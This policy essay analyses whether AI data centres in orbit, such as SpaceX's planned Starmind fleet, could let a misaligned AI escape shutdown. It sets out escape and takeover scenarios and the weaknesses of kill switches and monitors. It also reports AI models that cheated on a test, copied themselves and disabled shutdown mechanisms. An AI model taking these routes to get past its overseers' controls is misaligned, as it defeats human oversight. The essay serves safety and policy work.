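The current administration wants more satellites and fewer rules. According to Mondaq, the FCC's new licensing rules follow the maxim "get to yes". *Trump Administration Refocuses On Space In New Executive Order* (2025), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes President Trump's December 2025 order on space policy as part of a continuing push to cut regulation. The same month, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March, eight months before the FCC ruled on the Starmind application, Carr responded to Amazon's questions about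 whether SpaceX could deploy Starmind by suggesting that Amazon concentrate on launching its own satellites, according to IBTimes UK.

These attitudes can change after an accident or an election, and a misaligned AI would be a much better reason to act than a dispute about debris. The government's dependence on SpaceX would be harder to change. In June 2025 Trump fell out with Musk and threatened to cancel his government contracts. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded they could not cancel most of them, because the Defense Department and NASA needed the company's services. Starmind would add to that dependence if federal agencies ran their own AI on it.

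## Would orbital computing put a misaligned AI beyond human reach?

Every legal power over Starmind works by making someone at SpaceX send a command. If a misaligned AI were running on the satellites, nobody might be able to send that command, or the satellites might not carry it out. Governments would then have to rely on ground equipment, control of launches, or force. How well those would work depends on what the AI controlled, and there is little published research on this question for computers in orbit.

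### Who has written about it

Research on how governments could restrain AI has mostly overlooked orbital computing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to do so, including chip smuggling, cheaper training methods and society's growing dependence on AI. The list omits computers in orbit, although the paper appeared about seven months after SpaceX applied for Starmind. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about misaligned AI.

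*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the American policy institute RAND, examines three drastic responses to an AI that has spread around the world: an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI tools. Barnett doubts that even these would be enough, because some data centers are shielded against such a pulse. An internet shutdown would cut orbital data centers off from most of their users, but their chips would keep running.

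Leicht's *Escape velocity*, an essay about AI policy, gives the fullest argument that orbit would make a difference. Leicht assumes that the engineering and economics work out and asks what governments would lose. Forethought covers the subject more briefly, raising concerns about legal ambiguity and the power of SpaceX, which would control the rockets and also owns an AI developer. In Forethought's podcast *Will we put data centers in space?*, Avi Parrack, the lead author of Forethought's report, discusses what orbital data centers would mean for the possibility of pausing AI.

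Lawyers have focused on whether authorities can get access to the hardware. JURIST warns of "Legal Ghost Ships", processors that no court on Earth can seize, and points out that the launching country has no treaty duty to enforce another country's privacy laws. This gap matters for a European regulator with a complaint about an American satellite, but much less for an American court with authority over the operator.

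The engineering paper *Glass Box at Orbit* (2026) calls the lack of automatic checks on AI decisions in orbit an "existential architectural risk". It argues that people can take a ground data center offline for maintenance, but not an orbital one that runs alone for 86 minutes of each orbit. The 86-minute gap applies to a small satellite that talks to a single ground station, and even that satellite can receive an "off" command at its next contact. A fleet with laser relays would be in contact almost all the time.

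On AI safety forums, readers of Forethought's report debated whether anything short of a military strike could stop an operator with data centers in orbit. Several replied that the operator's owners and staff would still be on Earth.

### The argument that orbit would protect a misaligned AI

A government could not send troops into an orbital data center or cut its power, which Leicht notes are the ways people imagine stopping a runaway AI. It could still regulate the company and block its future launches, but it would have lost most of its control over the computers already in orbit. Leicht thinks an unprepared government would have two bad options in an emergency: shooting down its own industry's satellites or hoping the company still obeys court orders.

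The number of satellites makes a complete shutdown harder. Barnett estimates that a frontier model needs only a few GPUs to run, so a shutdown that reached 99.9% of a 10,000-satellite fleet could leave ten copies running.

Shooting the satellites down would also cost more than launching them. Forethought puts the price of an anti-satellite weapon at tens of millions of dollars. Its middle estimate for a gigawatt of computing in orbit is $35 billion over five years, or about $7 million for each 200-kilowatt satellite. Destroying all 5,000 satellites at $20 million a shot would cost $100 billion, before counting the damage from debris.

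Cutting off the satellites might work only temporarily. Leicht expects that an owner who lost a ground station could move to a backup site. Operators have also adapted to jamming. In 2026 Iranian jamming blocked more than 80% of Starlink's data, according to Forethought, and SpaceX's countermeasures reduced the loss to around 10% in some areas.

Courts can jail managers, and engineers can agree to send a shutdown command, but these controls work only while the company depends on people. Leicht expects AI agents running in orbit to eventually do most AI research and development. A company with few employees would have few people who could refuse to take part in a dangerous plan.

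Governments may also be slow to decide to act. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played the senior officials of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. A government that suspected a foreign rival might spend the first days preparing for a conflict with that rival instead of responding to the AI.

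### The argument that it would not

A misaligned AI could hide more easily on the ground than in orbit. A rack of AI chips that draws 100 kilowatts uses less electricity than a large supermarket, so it could run in an ordinary warehouse without attracting much attention. Barnett worries that smuggled chips may leave no records for investigators to follow. A satellite 70 meters wide shows up on radar from the day it launches, and anyone can calculate where it will be the next day.

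There is also very little computing capacity in orbit so far, with roughly the power of one or two modern racks in total. Forethought doesn't expect orbit to hold a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030. Existing FAA approvals for Starship's launch sites allow 145 flights a year, which Forethought estimates would carry about half a gigawatt, while forecasts for data centers on the ground reach perhaps 100 gigawatts by 2030. The FAA could raise the flight limit.

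Any large fleet would depend on SpaceX to grow. Forethought regards the company's Starship as the only rocket on course to launch computing at scale in the near term, with its rivals three to five years behind. A government that closed SpaceX's launch pads would stop both the fleet's growth and the replacement of failed chips. Forethought assumes that 9% of the chips in orbit would fail each year and that nobody would repair them, so a fleet without new launches would lose 38% of its computing in five years.

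Moving a model to orbit could even reduce one risk of losing control of it, the theft of its weights. Forethought thinks the weights, the numbers that make up the model, would be harder to steal from a satellite, which has no staff, visitors or USB ports. Thieves could still get in through the satellite's ground systems, as they could with any data center that has a network connection.

Both sides make reasonable arguments, partly because they address different questions. Skeptics are most convincing when they argue that an AI could not hide in orbit or grow there unnoticed, while those who fear an escape are most convincing when they argue that people might be unable to switch off a large fleet, even one everyone could see. Judging that second claim requires knowing who controls the satellites.

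### If the operator cooperates

An operator willing to shut down a misaligned AI can do so by command as long as trustworthy people run the control center and hold its codes. Being in orbit doesn't weaken human control in this case, since the command would reach nearly the whole fleet in about a minute.

An operator would probably take much longer to notice the problem than to fix it. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 to get the answers to a test. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to July 11–13 and says the company found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. A satellite could send out a copy of a large model in minutes, so by the time an operator understood what was happening, there might already be copies outside the fleet.

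The operator might also hesitate to shut the model down completely, because that would cut off every customer. It would be easier to act early with smaller steps, such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities or switching customers to an earlier version.

### If the operator or its government refuses

If only the company refuses, the law decides the outcome, because police can enter its offices. Enforcement would take hours or days, and it works as long as the people and the codes are within the government's reach. Leicht imagines an AI company that believes it is close to building superintelligence and stops responding to the government. Fines might not sway its managers, who would expect superintelligence to be worth far more. Arresting them or taking over the control center would be harder to ignore.

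Orbit makes some difference, because if an operator destroyed its own command codes, the government would have no quick way to turn off the chips. Few companies would do that, since they would lose control of a fleet worth billions of dollars. But a handful of people could make that decision, and the fleet could then keep running for years.

If a government protects the fleet, outsiders can only bargain with that government or threaten force. Leicht proposes that rivals deter a country from recklessly trying to have AI rapidly improve itself by threatening to destroy the satellites involved. He thinks this could work because a country can't hide satellites or put them in a bunker. He suggests that more countries build anti-satellite weapons for this purpose, though he calls such weapons "imprecise, escalatory, and sometimes suicidal".

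The threat works only while attackers can destroy satellites faster than the owner can replace them. If one Starship carried 50 satellites, as Starcloud's chief executive expects, a single flight could replace the satellites destroyed by 50 missiles. A country launching one Starship a month could then replace satellites faster than an attacker firing one missile a day could destroy them. Debris would eventually hinder the replacements, but by then it would have damaged the attacker's own satellites.

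Orbit changes the balance most when one state tries to stop another state's AI. On the ground, a few weapons aimed at a campus's electrical equipment could shut down a gigawatt of computing, though they would strike another country's territory and might kill people. Destroying satellites would kill nobody directly, so a government might be more willing to start, but shutting down as much computing would be much harder. This is mainly a problem between states, since the AI on board might be doing exactly what its government wanted.

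### If an AI controls the command link

If an AI decided which commands the satellites accepted, a court order to the operator would achieve nothing, even if the operator and its government both wanted to shut the satellites down. Someone would have to cut the fleet's contact with Earth, and success would depend on whether people still controlled the relay network.

If the operator rented its relay capacity from another company, that company could cut off contact within minutes. Starmind would be harder to isolate because SpaceX also runs the relay network, and the same failure might affect both systems. One working antenna in a country that didn't cooperate could restore contact, so the isolation would last only as long as everyone maintained it.

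An AI that people had completely cut off would be much less dangerous. It could still think and steer the satellites, including into other objects, but it could not send messages, move money or operate machines on Earth. People could wait for the hardware to fail, although if chips failed at Forethought's figure of 9% a year, a tenth of them would still be working after 24 years.

An orbital data center has no breaker within a technician's reach. If an AI took over the control software of a data center on the ground, a technician could still walk to the breaker and cut the power. That advantage depends on the AI being in one place, and an AI that could control a satellite fleet might well have copied itself to computers on the ground first. Orbit would have removed the simplest remedy and might have prolonged the emergency from hours to years, but it would not have caused the loss of control,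 which would have begun in systems on Earth.

### If an AI also controls factories and launch sites

An AI that also controlled the rockets could replace failed satellites, so people could not wait for the fleet to fail. They would have to take back or destroy one of the many things on the ground that the fleet needed. Barnett notes that a small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and that a handful of suppliers provide the specialized memory they use and the lithography machines that print their circuits. Leicht adds solar panels, whose production China dominates. Rockets also need fuel, launch pads and engines.

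Losing any one of these inputs for long would stop replacement, and the fleet would shrink. People can limit the fleet this way as long as they control at least one input that the AI cannot make or store in quantity. Chips are the best candidate. Barnett describes chipmaking as one of the most complex industrial processes ever developed and says new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature.

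If the AI controlled every one of these inputs, it would meet Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency, and satellites would be a minor part of the problem. An AI that could run chip factories and launch rockets could also run power plants or build solar farms on the ground, without paying for launches. Orbit would make its computers harder to attack, but the AI would already have escaped nearly every other check.

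The case still matters for policy because control could pass to AI systems gradually. For ordinary business reasons, a company might use them to run its factories, then its launch schedule, then its satellites. Each step would remove some of the people who could refuse an order, though no single step would look like an escape.

### Counting the chips

Several researchers have proposed international agreements to limit AI training. Barnett describes one in which countries ban training runs above a certain size, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, and track new chips from the factory. If countries didn't trust the monitoring, they could turn the chips off and let a rival's inspectors check that the power was off, but inspectors can't do this for chips in orbit.

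The satellites would be easy to count, since radars track them and countries register them. The chips inside would be harder to count, but an operator could not secretly run several times as many as a satellite's solar panels would power. It is harder for outsiders to estimate how many chips a warehouse on the ground is running, because it may have a large power supply for other reasons.

Heat could show whether a satellite was computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists infrared imaging as one way to find hidden data centers on the ground. A satellite that turned off its chips would have colder radiators and slightly warmer panels. A one-meter infrared telescope could make out details about seven meters across at 600 kilometers, barely enough to distinguish SpaceX's 110-square-meter radiators from the panels. Infrared images could confirm that a fleet had shut down,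 but not which model a working satellite was running or whether it was training or answering requests.

The best time to inspect a satellite is before launch. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests cameras, supplier records, and a chain of custody for chips, all of which would suit satellites well. Inspectors could count the chips as workers installed them, seal the satellite, and watch it go into the rocket. After launch, nobody could remove chips to sell them, or secretly add more without sending up another spacecraft. The satellite's owner would also lose the chance to open the hardware and tamper with its monitoring equipment, which the owner of a server on the ground can do at any time.

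However, an inspection would reveal little about the software. Operators can load new models after launch, and Forethought suggests that they might not load any weights until then, to protect them from theft. Governments might also refuse to let rivals inspect secret military satellites, just as Barnett expects them to resist inspections of military data centers.

Barnett would also like new AI chips to prove their location before they work. One method times a chip's signed reply to a server in a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. A satellite moves about 450 kilometers a minute, so the rule would have to specify an approved orbit instead of an address. Someone might falsely declare that chips in a warehouse were in orbit. The warehouse could imitate a satellite for one nearby server by delaying its replies, but it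 could not reply quickly enough to servers on other continents when the satellite was supposed to be overhead.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on large training runs, because nobody understands AI's dangers well enough to ban only the dangerous systems. To save effort, it would exempt computers that could not support such a run. A lone satellite with slow links might be exempt, while a close formation like Google's would not. But once a dangerous model existed, the lone satellite could run it. Barnett argues that governments would then have to monitor even small groups of chips, and that not training such models would be far cheaper.

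### Permission that expires

Leicht argues that governments should not let companies put AI chips in orbit without a remote kill switch, and suggests adding a dead man's switch, which stops the chips when an expected message does not arrive. For example, the satellite might cut power to its chips if it went seven days without receiving a signed permission.

This would help most if an AI controlled the command link. If the people who signed the permissions kept their codes on separate equipment, the AI could block the permissions but not forge them. Without new permissions, the whole fleet would stop within a week, regardless of its size or whether anyone could reach the satellites.

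A shorter renewal period stops a runaway system sooner, but it also makes a communications failure more likely to shut down a healthy fleet. If the lasers failed and the operator had to use the backup radio, one dish working continuously would need a full week to renew 10,000 permissions, so a one-day period would require seven dishes. A jammer could also shut the fleet down by blocking the renewals, which would make the switch unattractive to an army.

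Even a short timer might not keep a model from spreading, since a copy can leave the satellite in minutes. The switch also has to be out of the AI's reach. A timer that runs as software on the same computers as the AI is only as secure as those computers, so building it into the chips' power circuit would be safer. Engineers can't add such a circuit after launch.

Someone would also have to hold the codes. Leicht warns that a remote switch would concentrate a lot of power, and he doesn't want to leave it to an unconstrained executive. One remedy is to give codes to several people or institutions and require a minimum number of them to sign. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of having the code stolen and, separately, a 10% chance of being unable to sign when needed. The table shows the chance that thieves could renew permission themselves and the chance that a healthy fleet would shut down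 by mistake.

| Signatures needed | Thieves can renew permission | Healthy fleet shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 of 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Spreading the codes among five holders reduces both risks, but only if the holders fail independently. If all five used the same software, one flaw could expose them all, and a capable AI would be good at finding such flaws.

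The same rules determine who can stop the fleet. If it needs three of five signatures to keep running, three holders would have to withhold theirs to stop it. If the United States and China each held a code and both had to sign, either could turn off the other's satellites by withholding its signature. That would be a strong guarantee for an international agreement, but neither government would probably accept it for a system it relied on.

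### Other safeguards

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The bill is not specific to orbital computing. After a serious incident, such as an AI interfering with an order to turn it off, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act, and a request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. A company that ignored it could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. For a company at the bill's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, 25 days of maximum penalties would equal a year's revenue.

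The bill doesn't specify where the computers must be, so it would cover a model running in orbit. Its remedies would be weaker there. The government could check compliance through audits, on-site inspections or the system's own data, but inspectors can't visit a satellite. If an AI had taken over the fleet, the system's data would be the least trustworthy evidence. The bill applies only to companies that offer their technology to others, so a company that kept its most dangerous model to itself might avoid it. Semafor reports that AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable shutdown mechanisms.

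The National Law Review suggests certifying satellites before deployment and using remote attestation, in which a chip sends a signed statement of the software it has loaded. Attestation could show that a satellite was running an approved model but not that the model was safe, and it would fail if someone had compromised the chip's signing key before launch. *Glass Box at Orbit* proposes that satellites check an AI's decisions on board, which could catch mistakes between contacts with the ground. But a misaligned AI that controlled the satellite might also control the checker.

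Operators could also disclose how many satellites they have, when each will leave orbit and which ground stations they depend on, as the Lowy Institute, an Australian policy institute, recommends. Governments would then know in advance which connections to cut. But the institute also wants to make continuity of service mandatory, and a fleet that can keep working through an attack on its ground stations is harder for its own government to isolate.

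Competition policy involves a similar trade-off. Tokos wants the United States to take anticompetitive behavior by the major space communications companies seriously. More relay and launch companies would reduce the government's dependence on SpaceX and make SpaceX easier to punish, but they would also give an uncooperative operator more places to buy a launch or a connection.

The American government could already use the FAA's payload review and the FCC's licences to demand safeguards. Leicht expects the important choices to come in the next few years, as engineers design the chips and companies build the launch sites. SpaceX plans to launch the first Starmind satellites in 2027, and Nvidia has already announced the computer they will carry, so a power circuit with a timer would have to go elsewhere in the satellite or into a later version of that computer.
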